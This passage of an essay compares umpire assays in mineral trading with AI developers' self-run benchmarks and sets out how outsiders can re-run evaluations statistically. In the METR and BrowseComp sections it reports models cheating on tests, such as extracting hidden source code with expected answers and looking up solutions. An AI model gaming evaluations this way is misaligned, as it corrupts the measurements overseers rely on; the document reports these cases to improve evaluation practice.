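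A party could gain more from shading its result, and with less risk, if it saw the other party's result first. If the seller discloses 28.40%, the buyer can report 28.10% instead of its true result of 28.30%. The difference is exactly 0.30 points, which is within the limit. The mean falls from 28.35% to 28.25%, and the buyer saves $130,000 with no risk of going to an umpire. When both parties disclose simultaneously, the buyer has to guess the seller's result. If the buyer reports 28.10% and the seller reports 28.45%, the lot can go to the umpire, and the buyer then loses the saving.

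Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) let the refiner and the customer exchange results at an agreed time by email, in person or by telephone. Email is better than the telephone because neither side has to speak first, and it records when each side sent its figure. If the parties don't trust each other to send at the agreed time, they can both send their results to a neutral person who forwards them together.

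### Unequal laboratories

The costs of the procedure don't fall equally on both sides. Asahi won 80% of its umpire cases on the arsenic-rich doré and 86% on the clean doré. Murray attributes this to refiners' laboratories usually having more resources, more specialisation, and a longer record of what their methods can achieve. He doesn't say how many cases there were, and if there were only a few, chance could explain a high success rate. For example, 86% could mean six wins out of seven, and a laboratory no better than its opponent would win at least six of seven about one time in sixteen.

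A mine's laboratory can lose this often without any bias. Suppose both sides' errors are unbiased and normally distributed, and the mine's results scatter twice as widely as the refiner's and the umpire's. If 27% of lots exceed the limit, as they did for the arsenic-rich doré, the refiner will be closer to the umpire in about 78% of those cases. If only 5% exceed it, as for the clean doré, it will be closer in about 88%. Both figures are close to Asahi's. If all the scatter came from the assays, a mine that ran one assay for every four of the refiner's would have twice the refiner's scatter.

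Such a mine wouldn't lose gold on average, because its assays err both high and low. But it would pay most of the umpires' fees, and it might reasonably stop asking for an umpire. Running a few more assays per lot could well be cheaper than paying those fees. The umpire can also be wrong, particularly on difficult material that it tests less often than the refiner does, which is a good reason to settle on the middle value and not automatically on the umpire's.

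### Contracts that change the procedure

Umicore's guideline sets the splitting limit for assay exchange customers at 0.3 weight percent for every metal. If the two results differ by more than that, an umpire assays the material and the middle of the three results is used, as in the middle-value rule. The limit is three times the one at Asahi's two mines and is too wide for a metal present in small amounts. If a customer finds 0.20% palladium in its scrap and the refiner finds 0.05%, the results are within the limit and are averaged to 0.125%, so the customer would lose more than a third of the palladium it measured. The guideline isn't binding until both sides agree to it in writing, and a customer should ask for a separate limit for each metal before signing.

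Even the umpire's sample is one that the refiner took, and the customer has to choose the umpire from the refiner's list of three.

The coal trade sometimes uses what Datamine calls a challenge. If the buyer's result is within a set limit of the seller's, the parties use the average of the two. Otherwise, the seller's result stands. This protects the seller from unfounded complaints, but it rewards large overstatements, because the buyer has the least protection when the coal is worst. It also gives the buyer a reason to misreport its result. For example, if the seller certifies an energy content of 5,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the limit is 100, and the buyer finds 5,380, the buyer pays for 5,500 if it reports its true result but only 5,450 if it reports 5,400.

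Other contracts have no regular exchange. The Tor Minerals agreements in Law Insider's *Umpire Procedure* provide for an umpire only if the buyer's analysis shows that the product misses its specification. The seller then sends the retained sample, so the umpire tests whatever the seller chooses to put in the parcel. Under Erdenet's contract, one independent organisation samples and assays each lot, and both sides accept its result for the final settlement. The organisation keeps two of the four portions for a possible umpire, though the assay clauses give no condition for using them.

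Public inspectors aren't bargaining over a price, so they have no reason to split the difference between two results. In a US grain appeal, the second inspection result replaces the first. Anti-doping rules divide an athlete's urine between an A bottle and a B bottle. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask to have the B sample analysed, and the case based on the A result fails if the B sample doesn't confirm it. The B sample guards against laboratory mistakes, and it favours the athlete because a false accusation can end a career. Like the portion of a sample kept for an umpire, it shares any error in the primary sample, so it did not protect against the swaps at Sochi.

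### The coal certificates at ALS

An umpire sample protects against false results only if someone asks for it to be tested. ALS (2020), an Australian testing company, announced that an outside investigation had found evidence of altered certificates in its coal certification unit. Staff at four laboratories had amended about 45–50% of the certificates by hand, without justification, since 2007. The investigators found no evidence of bribery. According to the Newcastle Herald's *Newcastle lab at centre of international fake coal analysis scandal*, the changes made the coal look better than it was, and the unit issued about 3,000 certificates a year.

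*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v TerraCom Limited* (Jackman, 2025), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, shows how the contracts of one ALS customer, the coal producer TerraCom, allowed this. An independent laboratory, usually ALS, sampled and analysed the coal at the loading port. Its certificate determined the price, and the laboratory or TerraCom kept an umpire sample in case the final customer queried the quality. The contracts did not require a second assay before invoicing, so no routine comparison could reveal a problem.

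The people involved knew that the umpire was the main danger. In July 2018 an ALS employee told TerraCom's marketing manager that the moisture and ash reported for some coal didn't fit its energy value, and added, "Fingers crossed no umpire sample is requested". The manager replied that only Noble, the trader that bought and resold the coal, could ask for one, and that Noble knew all about the matter. That month, ALS reported 5,364 kilocalories per kilogram for a cargo on the *Medi Matsuura*, below the contract minimum of 5,450, and less than two hours later reported 5,468.

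The accounting firm PwC, which investigated for TerraCom's lawyers, found enough documents to compare 14 shipments. In 12 of them, a preliminary report showed a lower energy value than the invoice. The higher values added $1.15 million, or 1.4%, to invoices that would otherwise have totalled $80 million. But buyers could have rejected four shipments, worth $27 million, at the lower values, so getting the coal accepted was probably worth more than the higher price.

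A difference can have honest causes. Jackman noted that the preliminary tests seem to be relatively inaccurate and that coal can change during transport and storage. Two of the 12 shipments came from the whistleblower, who would naturally have picked suspicious ones, but PwC found the other ten itself. If honest corrections went up as often as down, all ten would go up only one time in 1,024. However, PwC could not determine the cause and never interviewed anyone from ALS.

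After the press reported the allegations in February 2020, JERA, one of TerraCom's major customers, asked for umpire tests of three cargoes. The testing company Bureau Veritas found energy values 22 and 29 kilocalories per kilogram above the certificates for two of them and 42 below for the third. These results are good evidence for those three cargoes if nobody had tampered with the samples, but JERA had to ask TerraCom to have ALS hand them over. The results are not evidence about the *Medi Matsuura*, because all three cargoes dated from after the whistleblower's complaint of August 2019, when anyone altering certificates would have had good reason to stop.

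When TerraCom's auditors assessed the allegations, they listed the buyer's right to an umpire among their observations. This gives the right too much weight if customers rarely use it, especially if the only company able to ask for an umpire is the one that knows about the problem.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, did not try to prove in court that TerraCom had taken part in altering certificates, and the court dismissed its case against four current and former TerraCom officers. TerraCom did admit that its public statements had harmed the whistleblower, and Jackman (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v TerraCom Ltd (No 3)*, imposed a penalty of A$7.5 million for that harm.

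The missing safeguard was a routine second assay that did not depend on a complaint. The unjustified amendments came after the laboratory had its sample, so another laboratory with an honest split could have caught them. Customers could have tested only some of the cargoes. If half of the certificates were false, umpire tests of five randomly chosen cargoes would have had a 97% chance of including at least one false certificate. A change as large as the 104 kilocalories per kilogram on the *Medi Matsuura* would probably have stood out, because the umpire and ALS differed by at most 42 kilocalories per kilogram on JERA's three cargoes.

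### Gold containers in Tanzania and coal in India

The ALS case at least had an umpire sample that somebody could have tested. Tanzania's government and the mining company Acacia had no agreed procedure for settling their 2017 dispute. The government had banned exports of metal concentrates, and a committee appointed by President John Magufuli examined 277 containers held at the port of Dar es Salaam. The committee reported several times as much gold as the export documents showed, but Acacia rejected the finding.

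Acacia could exchange assays with the smelters that bought its concentrate, but those results did not bind the government, which suspected the company of under-declaring its exports. Acacia and the government had not agreed, before anyone opened a container, on who would take the samples, who would keep sealed splits and which umpire both would accept, so each could dismiss the other's laboratory. Barrick Gold, Acacia's majority owner, eventually ended the dispute by negotiating a settlement that included a payment of $300 million.

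The price Indian power stations pay the state-owned producer Coal India depends on the coal's energy content. After years of arguments over quality, the two sides agreed that a third party, the publicly run Central Institute of Mining and Fuel Research, would sample the coal where it was loaded. Power companies still complained that the coal they received was worse than the coal they paid for. An umpire could re-test a sealed sample from the mine, but that would only show whether the first laboratory had measured it correctly. The coal might have become wet on the train, somebody might have replaced some of it, or the sampler might have missed the poor coal at the bottom of the wagon. The arrangement lacked a second independent sample on arrival and control of the coal between the two sampling points, for example with sealed wagons.

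## What AI developers control in their own tests, and what re-tests have found

In an assay exchange, the contract fixes the splitting limit, the umpire and often the method before either side has a result. An AI developer that tests its own model has no such contract with the people who read the score. It chooses the tasks, the checkpoint, the harness, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the runs to exclude and the results to publish, and it can often see early scores before it has finished choosing. Each choice can change the result by several points, and sometimes by far more, even if everything the developer reports is true.

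### Tasks and checkpoint

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, got two very different scores on SWE-bench Verified because they covered different sets of problems. The benchmark has 500 problems from real open-source software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that it passes hidden tests. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a page of AI research notes, gives Anthropic's basic result as 63.7% on 489 of the problems. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports 23% on the 42 problems that should take an engineer more than an hour.

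The tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct programs. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. The faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recite parts of the official solutions, which they had presumably seen in training.

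The audit covered only problems that a model had trouble with. It could find tests that were too strict, but most tests that let wrong answers through would be among the 362 problems it left out. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too, some of them because incomplete solutions pass.

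The developer then chooses which checkpoint to test and which settings to use. In September 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human players. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The foundation ran both tests itself, on the same games.

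The difference is mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of Sol, the previous model, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest entries once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old entries instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none" but with the better memory, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

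OpenAI argues that its settings match how customers use the model. ARC Prize argues that using the same minimal harness for every company allows a fair comparison, and that a truly general intelligence should cope with it. Both arguments are reasonable because the two harnesses measure different things. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the website's own launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This result, like the 99.9%, came from the harness with the better memory, which the quotation doesn't mention.

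### Elicitation and the number of attempts

RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the solution it started with, and 1 means it matched a human expert. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that Anthropic obtained 0.21 for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, while METR had earlier obtained 0.51 for the same model on the same tasks.

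In Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model scores 0.2386, and Anthropic considers its gain over the older model to be within the noise. So the choice of tester made about ten times as much difference to the score as the change of model. Anthropic names the four tasks in the card, describes them as a modified subset, and warns that the scores are "not directly comparable" with METR's because the two organisations' infrastructure differs. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there may have been a good reason. The card doesn't give enough detail to separate the effect of elicitation from that of the other differences, and Anthropic didn't discuss METR's higher score.

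Google DeepMind produced a larger gap on its own. Stein-Perlman reports that the company first gave one of its models a single attempt in a test of AI research ability and published a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If 0.15 were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would raise the score to about 0.73 (1 − 0.85⁸). These are early results, and the companies have since replaced all the models involved, but scores still depend on elicitation and the number of attempts.

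Multiple attempts can raise an advertised score too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 63.7% to 70.3% when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel and ranked them to pick one. The higher figure is fair only for customers who will pay for the extra attempts.

Better prompting doesn't help every model equally. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the older example of Google's PaLM. Asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its answers, but it often made PaLM's worse. Scores from plain prompts therefore made PaLM look stronger against its rivals than it was when people asked for step-by-step reasoning.

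### Scoring and exclusions

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

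| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, which is sometimes wrong, while counting it as success assumes that Sol could have. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which determine how long the horizon is. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so this outside assessment relied partly on the developer's own figures.

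A score can also include solutions that the model looked up. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports a test by Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro, but in 63% of its successes it had found the solution in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both, the score fell to 73.0%. Looked-up solutions had accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without help.

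Excluding tasks has a smaller effect but is harder to notice. OpenAI has used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems since o3-mini. A model that solves 380 of the 477 scores 79.7%, but it would score 76.0% on the full set if it failed the 23 that OpenAI left out. Anthropic used 489 problems and a planning tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude 4, it used all 500 problems, dropped the planning tool and switched reasoning off. It switched reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged that model's score over 25 trials, then went back to 5 trials for Opus 4.7. More trials only reduce random error, but the other changes can shift the score itself, so a chart that combines these results would partly show changes in method.

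### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model that would each score 70% in the long run. It tests each of them once, with a standard error of 2 points. Any one variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 73%, which is 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The chance that all ten score below 73% is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 50%. So half the time the best score will be 73% or more, and on average it will be 73.1%, about 3 points above the true value.

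The developer can truthfully write that its best variant scored 73%. The variants could also be ten prompts or ten settings for a single model. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants tried, from 1.1 points for the best of two to 3.7 for twenty and 5.0 for a hundred. These figures exclude error shared by all the variants, such as an easy set of questions that raises every score. A developer can remove the excess by testing the best variant again and publishing only the second result. A developer that wants a low score can publish the worst of the ten, which will be about 3 points too low.

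OpenAI discloses that it selects in this way. Forlini quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's launch post for Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". ARC Prize tested Astra with the better memory at six levels of reasoning effort. From the highest level to the lowest, the scores were 98.6%, 98.4%, 99.9%, 98.4%, 98.0% and 96.7%. The average is 98.3%, and the widely quoted 99.9% is the best of the six. It came from the third-highest level. There is no obvious reason for that level to beat the two above it, so some of the advantage is probably luck. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at the highest level, but the published post gave 99.99%.

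### A high score to sell, a low score to release

Anthropic could use both of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coding scores. It could point customers to the 63.7% as evidence that the model was useful. The model's 23% on the hard problems was part of the argument that it was safe to release, because the score was below 50%, the level Anthropic had set as the point where it could no longer rule out a dangerous degree of autonomy.

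This incentive affects every choice above. A test that rejects correct programs or allows only one attempt makes a model harder to sell but easier to declare safe. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate considerably. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of tries has a 65% chance of passing.

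In the most extreme case Stein-Perlman mentions, Meta used low scores on cyber tests as evidence that its model wasn't dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and one score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's test could not have shown that it was safe.

Developers do publish inconvenient results. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic reports that the model scored 69.7% on a set of virology tasks. A score below 50% would have ruled out the need for stricter safeguards, and Anthropic admits that the higher score doesn't settle whether they are needed. It also writes that the model scored too high on a biology benchmark for the benchmark to still rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, the Claude 4 report did not repeat this warning. He calls his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" because the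 companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples therefore show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Do outside scores agree?

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight companies.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
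|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The sample contained no large overstatements. But Epoch AI's test counted a difference as significant only if the developer's score was at least about 4 to 6 points too high, depending on the model, so a company that added 3 points to its score would have passed.

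The test is also less sensitive than it could be. A score of 73.2% on 198 randomly chosen questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, has a standard error of 3.1 points. Epoch AI gives almost exactly that standard error for Opus 4.1, so most of it probably reflects the choice of questions. The developers used the same questions, so both scores share that error, just as two assays of the same gold sample share the error of the primary sample. The difference between the scores should therefore be much less uncertain than the table suggests.

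The paired test for a steady bias in assays works better here. It has to exclude Mistral, which didn't publish a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's. The other seven developers' scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of 0.38 points. The ratio of the average to its standard error is 3.0, and with seven results, anything above 1.94 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If Mistral is included, the average falls to 0.7 points and the ratio to 1.1, which is not significant. There is therefore some evidence of a small, steady difference, but seven models is a very small sample. A difference of this size could arise if developers published the best of two or three runs, or if Epoch AI used slightly worse settings.

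Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25%. The GPQA comparison shows no sign that Epoch AI favoured OpenAI, since GPT-5's difference is close to the average.

Outsiders have checked few published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding, because scores on a multiple-choice test depend much less on the harness than scores on a programming task do. Some of the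 94 differences are also probably chance, since the threshold makes no allowance for random error.

Reuel and colleagues also looked for the settings needed to repeat a test. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the database doesn't cover.

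### Error, method or deceit

A discrepancy comes from a difference in method if someone following the developer's stated procedure would get the developer's figure. This is true of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, presumably of DeepMind's 0.15 and 0.72, and probably of the RE-Bench gap, though Anthropic published too little of its procedure for anyone to be sure. Sol's three time horizons all come from one tester and one set of runs, so they differ only in the scoring rule.

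The faulty SWE-bench tests were errors. OpenAI had helped create the Verified set and had recommended Pro, and it reported the faults in both. Anthropic corrected a smaller error against its own interest when it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 74.72% to 74.01%. According to the changelog of the model's *System Card* (2026), a better check for cheating had found nine more answers that the model reached in unintended ways.

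The changes to Astra's launch post are harder to classify. Forlini compared archived copies from 3 September 2026 and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest problems had fallen from 87.8% to 78%. By the next day, the hallucination rate was back at 4.2% and Fable 5.1's score was 83%. Two other Anthropic scores had gone up. This looks more like hurried correction than a plan to mislead, since OpenAI soon restored the less flattering hallucination rate. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that it had made fixes so the post would show its best estimates.

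Readers can't check that explanation for the hallucination rate because the system card omits the number of test questions, according to two Stanford researchers, including Reuel, who spoke to Forlini. A change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance with 200 questions, but almost certainly not with 5,000. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had temporarily withdrawn the post because of a software bug, then because of an internet outage, and finally for a reason it could not disclose. These changing explanations are a good reason to doubt its account of the withdrawal, but OpenAI says the withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores, and nothing in Forlini's article contradicts this.

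The best evidence of deceit concerns Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025. BusinessGhana carried a report that Meta had admitted promoting scores from a version of a model different from the one it gave developers. Each score may have been accurate for the version Meta tested, but anyone who took it as a score for the released model was misled. Meta denied artificially boosting the results. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini. LeCun was a senior insider, so his statement is some evidence, but it doesn't show who made the decisions or which scores were affected. An outsider who ran the same benchmark on the released model could have found the difference in scores without knowing Meta's intentions.

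## Re-running a developer's evaluation from outside

Epoch AI could compare its GPQA scores with the developers' because anyone can put multiple-choice questions to a public model. An assessor with access to the model but not to the company can repeat many other published tests, though those involving tools and long tasks take much more work. The results can show whether the developer's figure reproduces on the same tasks, whether it holds on fresh tasks, and whether it supports the safety claim the developer draws from it.

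A model that has memorised the solutions will reproduce its score every time the evaluation is re-run, but do badly on fresh tasks. Even if a model gets the same score on fresh tasks, that score can be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is if nobody tried hard to get its best performance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, distinguishes confirmation from robustness assessment. In a confirmation, the assessor examines the developer's own test, for example by repeating it or reviewing its method. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses their own method. It makes sense to repeat the developer's test first, because a different score then means that something differs between the two runs. A new test may give a different score simply because it measures something else.

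Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 360 of 500 cybersecurity tasks, or 72%, and argues that the model needs no extra safeguards because the score is below 80%.

### 1. State the claim

The assessor should record which model the developer tested, on which tasks, with how many attempts and which scoring rule, and what the developer concludes. The choice of harness depends on the type of claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the strongest credible setup for showing what a model can do, and a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses for comparing models. The developer in the example may have run an ordinary test, but its safety argument is about what the model can do at its best.

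An assessor checking a claim that one model beats another has to run both. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Twenty-two of the reports took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight re-ran the compared models under one setup.

A vague claim is hard to refute. For example, if the developer doesn't report the number of attempts, the assessor can re-run the evaluation with one, three and ten, but a match with one of these results is weak evidence because trying several settings makes an accidental match more likely.

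### 2. Fix the model version

The assessor should use a dated version of the model if there is one, and record the provider, the reasoning level and the dates of the runs. The provider matters because it may, for instance, have stored the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, which could affect the scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises assessors to check for such problems by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

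This advice is sensible, but an assessor who stops looking for faults as soon as the score matches will agree with the developer too often. Debugging is safer if the assessor does it on a few tasks that don't count towards the result, logs every change, and looks just as hard for faults when the score is too high.

If the developer tested an internal checkpoint that it never released, the re-run measures only the public model. The result is still useful to customers, but a gap between it and the developer's result isn't evidence that the developer tested badly. Even a matching version name doesn't prove that both tests used the same model, a problem discussed in the next section.

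### 3. Obtain or rebuild the harness

The assessor needs the prompts, tools, time and token limits, and scoring code. If the developer has published the code, the assessor should run it unchanged. Otherwise they have to rebuild the harness from whatever the developer has written about it, which is often very little. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one of the few settings needed for a re-run. Every result from tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps) lacked the evaluation plan and the limits.

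An undisclosed token budget can matter more than any other setting. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. So if the developer doesn't disclose its budget, a four-point gap between its score and the assessor's is almost no evidence about its honesty. The assessor can run the test at several budgets and report all the scores. If they range from 60% to 75%, the developer's reported 72% is attainable, but this is a weaker finding than reproducing the result.

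### 4. Set the tolerance before running

The assessor should decide in advance how large a gap to accept, since it is easy to justify a wider or narrower limit once the scores are in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it good practice to preregister the experiment, which means writing it down and approving it before testing the model.

The tolerance has to allow for the model's answers varying between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

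The assessor can calculate the tolerance in the same way as a splitting limit. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and one run on each side, honest runs will differ by less than 1.96 × 1.5 × √2, or 4.2 points, about 95% of the time. The tolerance shrinks as either side averages more runs:

| Developer's runs | Assessor's runs | 95% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 5 | 3.2 points |
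| 1 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 points |

The assessor can't reduce the margin of error on the comparison below 2.9 points by adding its own runs, because the developer's single run still has random error. If the developer doesn't say how many runs it averaged, the assessor has to assume a single run. If the developer published the best of ten runs, its figure will be about 2.3 points too high on average, and an accurate re-run will usually come out lower.

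Tests with few tasks need many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared programming agents on a single task and estimated that telling them apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

### 5. Run the developer's settings first, then your own

The first run should copy the developer's settings, including ones that look unwise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers vary less, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score.

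Suppose the re-run solves 340 of the 500 tasks, or 68%. If the assessor treats the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500) = 0.029

The gap of 0.04 is 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time, so the comparison does not establish a real difference.

But both runs used the same tasks. If the developer has published its result for each one, the assessor can count how many changed:

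| | Re-run solved it | Re-run failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's run solved it** | 320 | 40 |
| **Developer's run failed** | 20 | 120 |

The 440 tasks with the same result in both runs don't explain the gap. If only chance separates the runs, each of the other 60 is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The number of losses minus the number of gains then has a standard deviation of √60, or 7.7. The actual difference is 20, so *z* is 20/7.7, or 2.6. Chance produces a difference at least this large about 1% of the time.

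The first calculation did not show this because it includes chance variation from the choice of tasks, as do the standard errors in Epoch AI's comparison, even though both runs used the same tasks. Two runs with these scores but otherwise unrelated results would differ on about 210 tasks, with 115 lost and 95 gained, and the paired test would also give 1.4.

When few tasks have changed, the assessor should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. If 12 tasks are lost and 4 gained, *z* is 2.0, which looks significant at the 5% level, but the exact probability is 7.7%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for these comparisons that uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 tasks have changed.

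A *z* of 2.6 is good evidence of a difference between these two runs, but it doesn't identify the cause. The test assumes that tasks are independent, and a server fault during one run can spoil thirty of them at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a significant difference between two scores doesn't by itself show that the methods would still differ if somebody repeated both.

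The assessor should therefore repeat the re-run. If the two re-runs differ from each other on about 60 tasks, that many changes are normal, and only the lopsided split between losses and gains needs explaining. If they differ on only ten, the developer's setup was probably different from the assessor's. The same gap is weaker evidence on a less stable test. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points from SWE-bench Verified, about 112 tasks would change between runs, and a net loss of 20 would give a *z* of only 1.9.

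Repeating many benchmarks produces false alarms. If an assessor re-runs 20 tests from an honest developer and uses a 5% threshold for each, there is a 64% chance at least one will look wrong. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the required *z* to about 3.0, so a *z* of 2.6 would no longer be enough. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines a correction like this with paired results for leaderboards that compare many models.

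The assessor should wait until after this to try for a better score with other prompts, tools or a larger budget. Tuning these on the same tasks that produce the final score would inflate that score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five tasks for exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. With 500 tasks, this leaves about 125 for the final score. If the model solves 105 of them, it scores 84%, with a standard error of 3.3 points.

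OpenAI asks assessors who test what its models can do to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its own programming agent. This is reasonable because many customers use the models that way. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models, but a harness built by one competitor may work best with that company's models, so an assessor should add at least one other.

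### 6. Add held-out items

An assessor who re-runs the same 500 tasks can't tell whether the model saw their solutions in training. To find out, the assessor needs to test the model on tasks the developer has never had, preferably newly written ones.

With fresh tasks, the choice of tasks adds another error, like the primary sampling error in ore. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it data noise and notes that averaging over repeated runs can't reduce it. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One run on 100 such tasks has a standard error of 5.0 points. Averaging four runs reduces it to 3.5, but no number of runs can reduce it below 2.9.

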